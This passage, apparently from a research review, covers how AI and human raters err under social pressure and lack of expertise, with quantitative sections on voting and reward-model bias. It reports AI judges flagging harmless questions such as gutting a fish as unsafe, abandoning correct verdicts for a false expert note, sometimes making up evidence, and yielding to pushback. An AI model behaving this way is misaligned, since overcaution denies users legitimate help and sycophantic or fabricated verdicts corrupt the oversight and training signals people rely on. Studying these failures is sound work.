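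Working alone, the models wrongly flagged 36.4% of harmless items. This rose to 56.5% when the peers abstained and to 87.5% when the peers called the item unsafe. About 20 points of the 51-point rise came from a second request in which nobody expressed an opinion. The other 31 points reflect the whole message in which the peers called the item unsafe, including the names and wording, so we can't tell how much of the effect was social. All six models called the harmless question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe when alone and unsafe after that message.

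When peers contradicted the verdict a model had given while they were silent, the model switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time but to "safe" only 17% of the time. Safety training may have made the models lean towards caution, so that they accept warnings more readily than reassurances. Part of the gap may also arise because the two percentages come from different mixtures of items and models. The peers' influence kept growing with their number, whereas in Asch's experiment with people it levelled off at three. A vote among judges can also correct fewer errors when they all see the same message.

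*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) separated the effect of peers' statements on an answer from their effect on the answer's rating. A model answered a question, read statements by six named people, and answered again. Six judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once with the statements visible and once without. The answer was identical both times, so any consistent difference in the ratings came from the judge.

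Seeing the statements changed the ratings, making the peers' influence on the answer look larger with some judges and smaller with others. A developer therefore can't apply one correction to every judge. Hiding the discussion from the judge avoids the problem, much as clinical trials keep assessors from knowing which treatment a patient received.

### Judges that can check the facts

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the evidence a judge finds with tools, such as by running a program or opening a database, outweighs a misleading hint. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B judged AI agents' work on five sets of tasks, such as repairing software or moving data.

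Each judge examined the agent's work three times without a cue, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a note claiming that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict, and again took the majority of three. When the first verdict was correct, the note reversed it in up to 40% of cases, depending on the judge and the tasks. Taking a majority of three reduces random reversals, but the 40% figure still includes any that remain.

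In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and gave the work 0.99 out of 1. With the note, it confirmed the same 200 rows, gave 0.70 and failed the agent.

In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion, and then adopted the expert's instead. In the remaining cases, it made up evidence for the note or stopped investigating too soon. The Claude judges reversed correct verdicts somewhat more often on runs in which they took more steps, with correlations of about 0.2. This doesn't show that the extra steps caused the reversals, because difficult tasks may both take more steps and leave more room for doubt.

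Brown and colleagues varied the wording of the note with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stating that the work contained an error had much more effect than asking the judge to check for one. Notes attributed to a domain expert had more influence than notes attributed to an earlier AI judge, and notes that said "definitely" had more than notes that said "might". A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length. A developer who wants to pass on an earlier reviewer's concern should therefore phrase it as something to check.

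Trusting an expert is often sensible. If a judge is right 85% of the time and real expert notes are right 95% of the time, the judge would do better by always following the notes. The 40% upper figure includes only correct verdicts that a false note overturned, but notes can also correct mistaken verdicts. Brown and colleagues found that simple safeguards reduced the harmful reversals but also made the judges discard helpful corrections. Trusting the expert is harder to defend in the database case, because the judge had counted the rows and had better evidence than the expert's word.

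### Noticing a change and giving way to pressure

Wu's experiment distinguishes AI judges that fail to notice a mistake about their own choice from those that give in to pressure. Fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, each compared 200 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and explained their choices. A follow-up message then either calmly told the model it had chosen the other answer, correctly stated its choice and pressed it to change, or correctly stated its choice without pressure.

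Nine of the fifteen models accepted the calm misstatement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. Under explicit pressure, the median acceptance rate was 91.4% across thirteen models. Wu excluded the other two because their version of the test had a flaw. Failure to notice can't explain the high rate under pressure, because the message applying the pressure stated the model's choice correctly and the model's own reasons were still in the conversation.

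The models therefore complied with the pressure rather than losing track of their choice. In a person, this would look like normative influence, but a model could also have treated the objection as a sign that its first choice was mistaken. The 91.4% acceptance rate is also not an error rate, because many HH-RLHF pairs have no clearly better answer. The human participants in Wu's study agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time. Repeating the test on pairs with known answers would show how often compliance produces an error.

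Some models relied on their written reasons to notice the misstatement. When Wu had the models initially give a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting the misstatement rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, while six detected nearly every misstatement with or without reasons. A developer can avoid most of this problem by asking for one verdict and saving it, since the pressure arises only when someone asks the judge to reconsider.

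### Questions the judge can't answer

A judge that can't solve a problem may still recognise a good solution. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this holds for factual questions. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and another 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning came from an existing benchmark. Human experts marked 1,200 answers by six models. Five of those models then judged pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, and had to pick the correct one.

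The table shows each judge's agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The judge received no reference answer, its own answer as a reference, or a reference written by a person.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
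| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

The judges were much less reliable on questions they couldn't answer, and giving them a correct reference answer restored most of the lost reliability. GPT-4o did even worse when it used its own wrong answer as the reference, probably because it then favoured answers that repeated its mistake, which turned low reliability into a bias. A rater who shares the user's false belief about the colour of the sun makes the same kind of error.

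A subtly wrong reference can be worse than none. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement averaged over the five judges was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with a human answer, and 0.21 with a human answer edited to be wrong. With GPT-4o's own answers, which people had confirmed were correct, agreement was 0.61, so checking a model's answers may be nearly as good as writing new ones. The checking matters because 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written reference answers that came with the existing benchmark were wrong or badly reasoned.

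Current models are better than all of these judges and would know the answers to many more of the questions. But developers often need labels for problems at the limit of what models can solve, where the judge may not know the answer either.

### Evidence from newer judges

AI judges from 2026 still depend on reference answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 families grade answers to Taiwanese national examinations. When the judges had the official answer, a small, cheap model graded as well as the best models in the comparison. Removing the detailed scoring criteria but keeping the official answer did not measurably change the judges' reliability, which was 0.880 before and 0.888 after.

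Removing the official answer as well cut reliability to 0.628 and raised scores by an average of 7.4% of full marks. The official answers, when graded without a key, received only 95.7% of full marks. Lin's measure of reliability is agreement among the judges, so it would not detect an error they all made. Guerra and colleagues checked ratings against answers of known quality. Their judges rated correct answers 4 or 5 in 73.3% of cases without seeing the right answer, and in 97.5% when they saw it.

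In both experiments, judges without a reference were worse at separating good answers from bad ones, which corresponds to a low κ in the log-odds model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) shows how much of this comes from missing knowledge. On 500 pairs, a judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 without help, 0.852 with the relevant background knowledge, and 0.919 with a reference answer. Guessing would give 0.5. Background knowledge gave about three quarters of the improvement that a reference did. Part of the remaining gap arises because a correct answer often repeats the reference, so the judge only has to match the two.

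Similarly, *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, reports that a scoring rubric raised an AI judge's correlation with expert grades from 0.204 to 0.627. However, someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt for eliciting quality scores, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

References can also mislead a judge when a question has several acceptable answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined 26 answers that people judged factually correct but that didn't match the reference list. Judges with only the list gave them average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges with facts from Wikipedia gave them 0.65 to 0.78. A developer who relies on an incomplete list therefore makes up for the judge's lack of knowledge but biases it against correct answers that the list omits.

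Feng and colleagues built a grader that accepts answers matching the reference and judges the rest using retrieved facts. It searches using only the question, so a wrong answer can't influence what it finds. On new answers, its average error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best grader that used only the references. It rejected far fewer correct answers than that grader (0.082 against 0.198) but gave more credit to wrong ones (0.073 against 0.027). If accepting wrong answers does more harm in training than rejecting correct ones, the reference-only grader may still be preferable.

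### Instructions that reward agreement

A judge can also favour agreement because of its instructions. Developers usually give an AI judge a rubric, which might reasonably include "be supportive". Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether values like this can make a trained model more sycophantic. They started with 3,602 values derived from a catalogue of values seen in real conversations with AI. An automated search then picked 20 distinct values likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy, user-centricity and social harmony.

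The team compared rubrics that emphasised these values with paired rubrics that suppressed them. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small 2024 model, by reinforcement learning, with an AI judge applying the rubrics. After 1,000 training steps, the rubrics that emphasised the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than those that suppressed them, and agreeability was 0.17 points higher on the 0 to 6 scale. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

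The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach a model to agree when it shouldn't. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the team searched for values that would cause it and trained only one model. The 2.95-point difference is also between two kinds of rubric, so part of it may come from the suppressed rubrics reducing agreement.

Such a rubric in effect writes a bias term into the judge's instructions. Every judge that uses it is likely to share that bias, even without giving way to a user or lacking knowledge. A developer could test for this bias before training by running the judge on pairs in which a warm answer endorses a false claim and a plainer one corrects it. If the warm answer wins too often, the developer could clarify in the rubric that support doesn't include agreeing with a false claim.

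Telling a judge to ignore a cue is less dependable. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to ignore the order of the answers, but all eight typed decision models still changed some verdicts when the answers swapped places. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, warning judges about known biases reduced those biases by at most 19% on preference pairs and 14% on factual questions.

### A critic for a weak judge

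If nobody has a reference answer, a stronger model could point out errors for a weaker judge to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model wrote a solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Automatic tests or the hidden solution supplied the true label.

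In the baseline, called consultancy, the strong model also argued for its solution. In debate, a critic read the solution and could argue either that it was right or that it was wrong, so no model had to defend an answer it would have rejected. Some earlier experiments forced the consultant to argue for wrong answers, which made debate look better by comparison.

The table shows the share of problems each model solved on its own and how many points higher the judge scored with debate than with consultancy. The score averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

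| Strong model and judge | Task | Strong model solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

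Debate helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair was 14.0 points, but only 7.3 with a simpler prompt, so the size of the benefit depends on the set-up. Where debate helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. Approving fewer wrong solutions is useful for training, because a model rewarded for a wrong solution learns to produce more like it.

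The gap in solving ability doesn't explain which pairings benefited. Qwen3.5-122B solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than its judge and gpt-oss-120B solved 8.7 points more, but only the Qwen judge gained. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did much less of its own checking once it had the critic's claims. With only five pairings, this explanation is a hypothesis.

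A judge that simply accepts the critic's word may replace an expertise error with a social-pressure error. Brown and colleagues' results on wording suggest asking the critic for something the judge can verify, such as an input that makes the program fail. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. A critic's claims are easy to check in code and logic puzzles, but Elasky and colleagues leave open whether a critic would help a weak judge with questions that no program can settle.

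## Comparing the two errors and pooling raters

A judge that wrongly accepts a critic's claim may have given in to the critic or may have been unable to check the claim. The same two explanations are possible when a person prefers the answer that agrees with a user about two medicines. These two errors differ in several ways that can help distinguish them.

| | Social-pressure error | Expertise error |
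|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A user's stance, or the visible opinions of others | A question beyond the rater's knowledge, or work the rater can't see |
| Direction | Towards the stance, so it reverses when the stance does | None if the rater guesses; otherwise towards the better-presented answer or a misconception |
| Do raters share it? | Largely, if they all see the same stance | Not if they guess; often, if they hold the same misconception or trust the same signs |
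| Does confidence reveal it? | Often not, since the rater may know the truth or fully trust the user | Yes for a rater who knows they are guessing, no for one with a misconception |
| What removes it | Hiding the stance and other people's votes | Reference answers, tools, training or experts |

Direction is the easiest of these differences to test because a researcher can reverse the stance in the prompt and see whether the rater's choices reverse too.

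### Crossing the user's stance with difficulty

An experiment could separate the two causes by varying both. Raters would compare pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. The user would state no belief in a third of the prompts, a true belief in another third, and a false belief in the rest. Half of the pairs would be easy for the rater to judge and half would be hard.

The table uses the log-odds model to show how often raters would choose the incorrect answer under four assumptions. The correct answer is always 2 points better. κ is 1 on easy pairs and 0.1 on hard pairs, except in the row for pressure alone, where it stays at 1 because the raters know the answers to the hard questions too. The bias b is the amount a stance adds to the log-odds of choosing the answer that agrees with it.

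| Cause | Easy: no stance, true, false | Hard: no stance, true, false |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance alone (b = 0) | 12%, 12%, 12% | 45%, 45%, 45% |
| Pressure alone (b = 1.5) | 12%, 3%, 38% | 12%, 3%, 38% |
| Both, acting separately (b = 1.5) | 12%, 3%, 38% | 45%, 15%, 79% |
| Ignorance makes raters more open to pressure (b = 0.5 on easy pairs, 3 on hard ones) | 12%, 8%, 18% | 45%, 4%, 94% |

When raters err only from ignorance, their error rate is the same for every stance. That rate can exceed one half if they judge by appearances and the incorrect answer looks better. When raters err only because of pressure, the three rates are the same on easy and hard pairs.

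The last two rows are harder to tell apart. When the causes act separately, a false stance adds 26 percentage points of error on easy pairs and 34 on hard ones, although the bias is 1.5 in both cases. A larger rise on hard pairs therefore doesn't prove that ignorance makes raters more open to pressure. To test that, the analyst has to compare log-odds. With 200 independent labels in each cell, the estimated difference between the two biases would have a standard error of about 0.4, so the experiment would easily detect a rise from 0.5 to 3 but could miss one from 1.5 to 2.

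The true stance also matters because following the user can be sensible. If users are right 80% of the time on hard questions, raters in the bottom row would err on 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 94% = 22% of the hard pairs, about half as often as when nobody states a belief. But most of these errors would favour a user who is wrong.

The researchers should measure difficulty separately for each rater, since a pharmacist and a programmer find different questions hard. Human raters should see each pair only once, because they would remember it. Asking them afterwards which claim is true would separate those who believed the user from those who were being kind.

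### The closest experiments

No published study seems to have run this whole design on people or AI judges comparing answers. The closest experiments use AI models that answer questions themselves. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, with reasoning mode switched off, a question with no opinion attached. A scripted user then pushed the same wrong answer three times.

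Some questions came in matched pairs about the same logic puzzle. A single clue contradicted the user's answer in the easy version, while the hard version required the model to combine between 4 and 16 clues to rule it out. Among conversations that didn't start with the user's answer, the models eventually adopted it in 6.4% when one clue was enough and in 48.0% when 12 or 16 were needed.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether each model could solve each hard question without pressure. The models gave in 3.5% of the time on questions they usually solved and 35.5% of the time on questions they rarely solved. When retested with maximum reasoning, two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, solved at least 98% of the hard puzzles and never adopted the user's answer. Appeals to authority, popularity or emotion had no more effect than plain repetition.

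This looks like the pattern in the bottom row, but a constant bias could produce much of the difference, because a model with weak grounds for its answer needs less pressure to abandon it. The measure also counts every time a model adopts the user's answer, even when this adds no error. A model that rarely solves a puzzle would usually have been wrong anyway, so the user mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. The damage could be greater in a preference pair, where a rater who would have been right half the time by guessing might now reliably choose the wrong answer. Because the user was never right, these tests can't show how much a correct stance would help.

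In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured certainty by asking seven models the same exam question 50 or 100 times. They called a model certain if it gave the same answer every time. They then had the model answer a shorter version of the question, proposed a new, incorrect option, and asked whether it would switch.

| Questions | Switched when certain | Switched when uncertain |
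|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Models switched answers more often when they were uncertain, but they still switched often when they were certain. Guo and colleagues call the switching under certainty pure sycophancy and compare it to normative influence. They compare the increase under uncertainty to informational influence. The term "pure sycophancy" may be too strong, because a model that always gives the same answer can still treat a new option as a hint that it was wrong. Some switches also started from a wrong answer.

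Models differ too. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tested AI tutors and found that GPT-5.2 gave way to authority and to social pressure about as often when it was confident as when it was not. For most of the models in these experiments, though, ignorance and pressure compound each other. Whether that holds for people who rate answers has yet to be tested.

### When a majority vote helps

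A majority vote can reduce errors that a developer can't remove, but only if most raters don't make them. If most raters do, the vote makes the wrong label more likely. Suppose nine raters judge a pair independently. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 73% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 27% of the time.

With input-dependent error, both situations occur in one dataset. Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time on half of the pairs and 30% of the time on the other half, perhaps because the second half contains popular misconceptions. Each rater's average accuracy is 60%, as before. But a majority vote of nine raters who don't influence one another is right on 99.9% of the first half and 10% of the second, or 55% overall, which is worse than a single rater.

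A developer who looked only at the average of 60% would expect the vote to reach 73%. The shortfall arises because the raters err on the same pairs. The correlation ρ between two raters' errors measures this. It is 0 if one rater's errors are unrelated to the other's, and 1 if they always err together. The effective number of raters is then

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

An average over n correlated raters has the same variance as an average over n_eff independent ones. In the example, ρ is 0.375, so the nine raters are equivalent to 2.25 independent ones. If ρ were 0.95, they would be equivalent to about 1.05. Adding raters never raises n_eff above 1/ρ, which is about 2.7 in the example.

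The formula measures how much the raters' errors vary together, not whether the raters are right. Nine independent raters who are each right 40% of the time have an effective number of nine, but their majority vote is usually wrong. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, warns similarly about panels whose members share the same training. If the biases of twelve evaluators correlate at 0.9, averaging removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, while it cuts random noise to 29% of one evaluator's. Averaging doesn't reduce any bias that all evaluators hold equally. The panel's average barely changes from one occasion to the next, and a developer could easily mistake that stability for accuracy.

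### AI juries and correlated errors

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) audited juries of AI judges. In most juries, one model judged the same pair several times, with some randomness in its output. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to fool judges, the estimated correlation between votes was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models. Five Qwen3 votes therefore carry about as much information as 1.05 independent votes.

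The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Five independent votes would have reduced its accuracy to about 43%, because the model was wrong more often than right. The correlation between votes therefore also kept pooling from making errors more frequent.

Yang, Hou and Yang then predicted each jury's accuracy. When they assumed independence, the median error was 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, another set of comparisons. It fell to 0.8 and 0.4 points when they used a beta-binomial model, which gives every pair its own probability of a correct vote and uses ρ to set how widely those probabilities vary. They estimated ρ from the jury's own votes, so the close match is better evidence about the cause of the shortfall than about how well the model would predict a new jury's accuracy.

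Repeating one model is the least promising way to build a jury, and combining different models works better. Kohli (2026) tested nine now-outdated models from seven companies in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. For three tasks about everyday sentences, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. In the fourth task, RewardBench, the models judged which of two chatbot answers was better.

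| Task | Mean error correlation | Effective judges | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Forecast for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation fits? (AlphaNLI) | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which answer is better? (RewardBench) | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

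On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, but even then they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items they agreed on.

When Kohli measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, shared difficulty explains only 7% to 14% of the gap between the forecast and the result on MNLI. The judges shared errors even on items that people found easy. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. More elaborate voting rules barely helped. Dawid and Skene's method scored slightly below a simple majority on MNLI, and no reliable method closed more than 11% of the gap on any task.

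Kohli estimates that panels of people on the three sentence tasks are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the AI panels. But the correct answer was whatever most people chose, so a misconception held by most people would count as correct rather than as a shared error. The estimate is therefore little evidence of how independent people's votes are on questions where most of them are misinformed.

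Choosing judges from different companies helps less than expected. In Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels online shopping data, found a clearer benefit from variety. Across its 21 judge configurations, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The whole panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every individual judge. A developer should therefore compare a panel with its best member on items with known answers before paying for the whole panel.

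High agreement can also come from the scoring instructions. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), judges that each wrote their own rubric agreed weakly, with an average correlation of about 0.24. Sharing the names of the qualities to score, such as clarity, raised the correlation to about 0.62. Agreement alone can't show whether the names helped the judges measure the same qualities or led them to rely on the same superficial signs.

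### Errors that every rater shares

Measuring how raters' errors correlate requires knowing the correct scores. Without those, we can't tell which way the raters lean as a group, even when they disagree. Suppose three raters each give 2 points to an answer that corrects the user, and give 1, 2 and 3 points respectively to an answer that agrees. Perhaps the agreeing answer deserves 0, and the raters add 1, 2 and 3 points out of kindness. Or perhaps it deserves 3, and they deduct 2, 1 and 0 points because they dislike flattery. The correcting answer is better under the first explanation, and the agreeing answer is better under the second. The scores show that the raters' leanings are one point apart, but not which rater, if any, is neutral.

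*Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) proves this for reviewers with different ideologies. Whenever two items differ in how they appeal to an ideology, another set of qualities and leanings fits every rating but reverses the order of the items. The method it studies is sure to recover the right order only if the reviewers' leanings average zero. In the example, assuming a zero average would put the agreeing answer at 2, the same as the correction. That assumption is reasonable for a politically balanced crowd, but it is hard to defend for a bias towards agreement because most raters may lean the same way.

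The same limit applies to one judge's preference for elaborate answers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, fitted different sizes of this bias to 48 sets of real verdicts. Every size fitted equally well once the estimated qualities adjusted to it, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't help identify the right one. Showing the judge terse and elaborate versions of the same content did help, because quality stayed fixed while presentation changed. The crossed experiment applies this idea to the user's stance.

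*CARE* (2026) combines AI judges' scores by modeling the influences the judges share, such as a bias toward long or formal answers. Such methods can use more of the structure in the scores than a majority vote does, but they need an assumption or outside evidence to identify which shared influence is quality.

Trusted answers supply that evidence only if whoever writes them doesn't share the raters' bias. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that otherwise the estimate of the shared error will be wrong, with no sign that it is. For example, if crowd-workers who wrongly believe that two medicines are safe together also write the reference answer, raters with the same belief will appear correct. A database of drug interactions is a better source, and for code a developer can run the program.

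### Weighting votes by confidence

A more selective vote could give less weight to raters who are unsure. AISI lists this among its open questions about human raters and suggests techniques similar to those of Bahrami and colleagues (2010). A developer could discount choices that a rater marks as unsure. If the correct answers to some questions are known, the developer could instead discount raters whose stated confidence poorly predicts whether they are right.

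Weighting votes by confidence should work best when raters know that they are guessing. Suppose three pharmacists and six laypeople judge the pair about the medicines. Each pharmacist is right 90% of the time, and each layperson guesses. A simple majority of all nine is right 82% of the time. If everybody reports their confidence honestly, the laypeople's votes get no weight, and the majority of the pharmacists is right 97% of the time.

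If the six laypeople instead share a misconception and feel 95% sure, weighting votes by confidence makes the result worse. A natural weight for confidence c is log(c / (1 − c)), which gives each layperson 2.9 and each cautious pharmacist who reports 80% only 1.4. The three pharmacists lose the simple vote by six to three and the weighted vote by about 17.7 to 4.2.

Weighting by confidence is also a weak remedy for pressure. A kind rater may be sure which answer is true and equally sure about choosing the other. Asking this rater which answer is true would help, but asking how confident they are in their preference would not. A rater who trusts the user may become more confident after reading the user's claim, so the developer should record confidence before showing the claim. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this would flag some of the vulnerable judgments, though their models also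 switched answers on 10% to 29% of the questions they had seemed certain about.

Confidence can be useful even when it isn't used to weight votes. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) group an AI judge's verdicts by confidence and use a few human labels to estimate the judge's error rates in each group. Suppose the judge calls half of the answers in one group faulty, and human labels show that it catches 70% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 40% of sound ones. If the true share of faulty answers is θ, then 0.7θ + 0.4(1 − θ) = 0.5, so θ is about 33%.

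Shen and colleagues' method can detect a confident misconception, because the judge's error rate in the confident group will be high. Grouping by confidence cut the squared error of the estimates by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, and it helped most when there were few human labels. The method estimates how often a model fails overall, but it doesn't identify which individual labels are wrong.

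### Letting raters talk

Discussion can spread knowledge that a majority vote would override. Suppose each of five raters has a 30% chance of knowing whether the medicines interact, and otherwise guesses. A majority vote is right 76% of the time. There is an 83% chance that at least one rater knows. If that person always convinces the others, the group is right 92% of the time, including times when nobody knows and the group guesses correctly. If the most forceful speaker wins regardless of knowledge, the group is right 65% of the time, the same as one rater alone.

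Discussion should therefore help most with expertise errors that somebody in the group can correct by pointing to evidence, such as a warning on the packet. It helps less when everyone holds the same misconception. It could help with social pressure if a colleague openly questions the user's claim, but it also adds pressure from the group. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, for example, a shared prize made people conform more. AISI says discussion can greatly improve collective accuracy, citing Navajas and colleagues (2018), but leaves open whether it would improve the training of AI models.

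Yang, Hou and Yang tried a version with AI judges, in which two models exchanged up to three rounds of rebuttals. When the small Qwen3-4B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, the final verdicts were right 89.7% of the time. GLM-5.1 alone was right 90.0% of the time, so the developer could have used it without the debate. The software also recorded a default verdict whenever it couldn't parse a model's reply, and didn't count how often this happened, so some of the apparent changes in verdict during the debates may not have come from the arguments.

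If a developer splits nine raters into three groups of three that never meet, and each group reaches its own consensus, the developer gets three verdicts on each pair instead of the one that all nine would reach together. The developer can then use disagreements between the groups to decide which pairs to send to an expert.

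## How structured error changes the reward model

Pooling raters removes some errors but leaves others in the labels. If most raters prefer an answer that endorses a user's false belief about two medicines, nothing in the data marks those choices as mistakes, and the reward model learns from them as it does from any other.

### Why more labels don't remove a bias

Let p be the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer in a mixed pair, and q the probability that the reward model predicts. With unlimited labels, the average loss on that pair is

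−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p) measures how unpredictable the raters' choices are, and no reward model can reduce it. The KL term measures how far the prediction is from the raters' behaviour, and it is zero only when q = p. The best reward model therefore reproduces the raters' choice probabilities exactly, whatever the reasons behind them. In the log-odds model, the reward gap this reward model learns between two answers is κ times the true gap in quality, plus b.

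More labels reduce sampling error but don't remove structured error. In the illustration from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, strain turned an even split into 53% for one answer. With 100 independent labels, chance alone moves the observed share by about 5 points, so the 3-point bias is hard to see. With 10,000 labels, chance moves the share by only about half a point, and the reward model learns the bias accurately.

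### Why only mixed pairs matter

Shapira and colleagues worked out when biased choices produce a positive reward tilt, meaning that agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Comparing two agreeing answers may reveal which is better written, but it doesn't show whether raters prefer agreement to correction, which requires pairs with one answer of each kind.

Their mixed-pair bias statistic, B(x), averages the log-odds of choosing agreement over all mixed pairs for a prompt:

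B(x) = average of log[P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁)],

where y₁ is an agreeing answer and y₀ a correcting one. The average weights each answer by how often the language model would write it before this training. If raters choose agreement 60% of the time on every mixed pair, B is 0.41.

Theorem 4 shows that B equals the reward tilt when the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly. This is because the fitted score gap for each mixed pair equals the log-odds of the raters' choice, and averaging those gaps gives the mean score of the agreeing answers minus the mean score of the corrections. B and the tilt also have the same sign under other formulas that turn scores into choices, as long as the developer fits the formula that the raters follow.

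Despite its name, B reflects true quality as well as bias. It equals the bonus for agreement minus κ times the average quality advantage of corrections, so the same social pressure can make B positive for raters with a low κ and negative for those with a high κ.

### When most comparisons favour agreement

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still get a lower average score than corrections. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers about the medicines only mildly reassure the user, and the other 10% also suggest doubling the dose. Raters slightly prefer mild reassurance to a correction, but they almost never choose the dangerous advice.

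| Agreeing answers | Share | Chance of beating a correction | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild reassurance | 90% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Dangerous advice | 10% | 1% | −4.60 |
| Weighted average | | 54% | −0.09 |

Agreement wins 54% of comparisons and has the advantage in 90% of mixed pairs, but the reward tilt is −0.09 because rare, heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the tilt can be negative however often agreement wins, but the more extreme cases are implausible. If 95% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 95% of the time, the remaining 5% would need a chance of winning below one in a trillion trillion to make the tilt negative. This possibility therefore matters mostly where the preference for agreement is mild. The audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues found such mild preferences, but it counted wins, so its totals don't show whether a reward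 model trained on the same data would have a positive tilt.

Because real choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, B can have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing answers and two corrections in which B is 0.32 but the fitted tilt is −0.07. Raters favour agreement in only one of the four mixed pairs, but they favour it there by 98% to 2%, which outweighs the other three pairs in the average log-odds. The Bradley-Terry fit instead matches agreement's average win rate across the mixed pairs, which is only 48%.

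Theorem 5 limits how far apart B and the tilt can be:

tilt ≥ B − e / [d(1 − d)].

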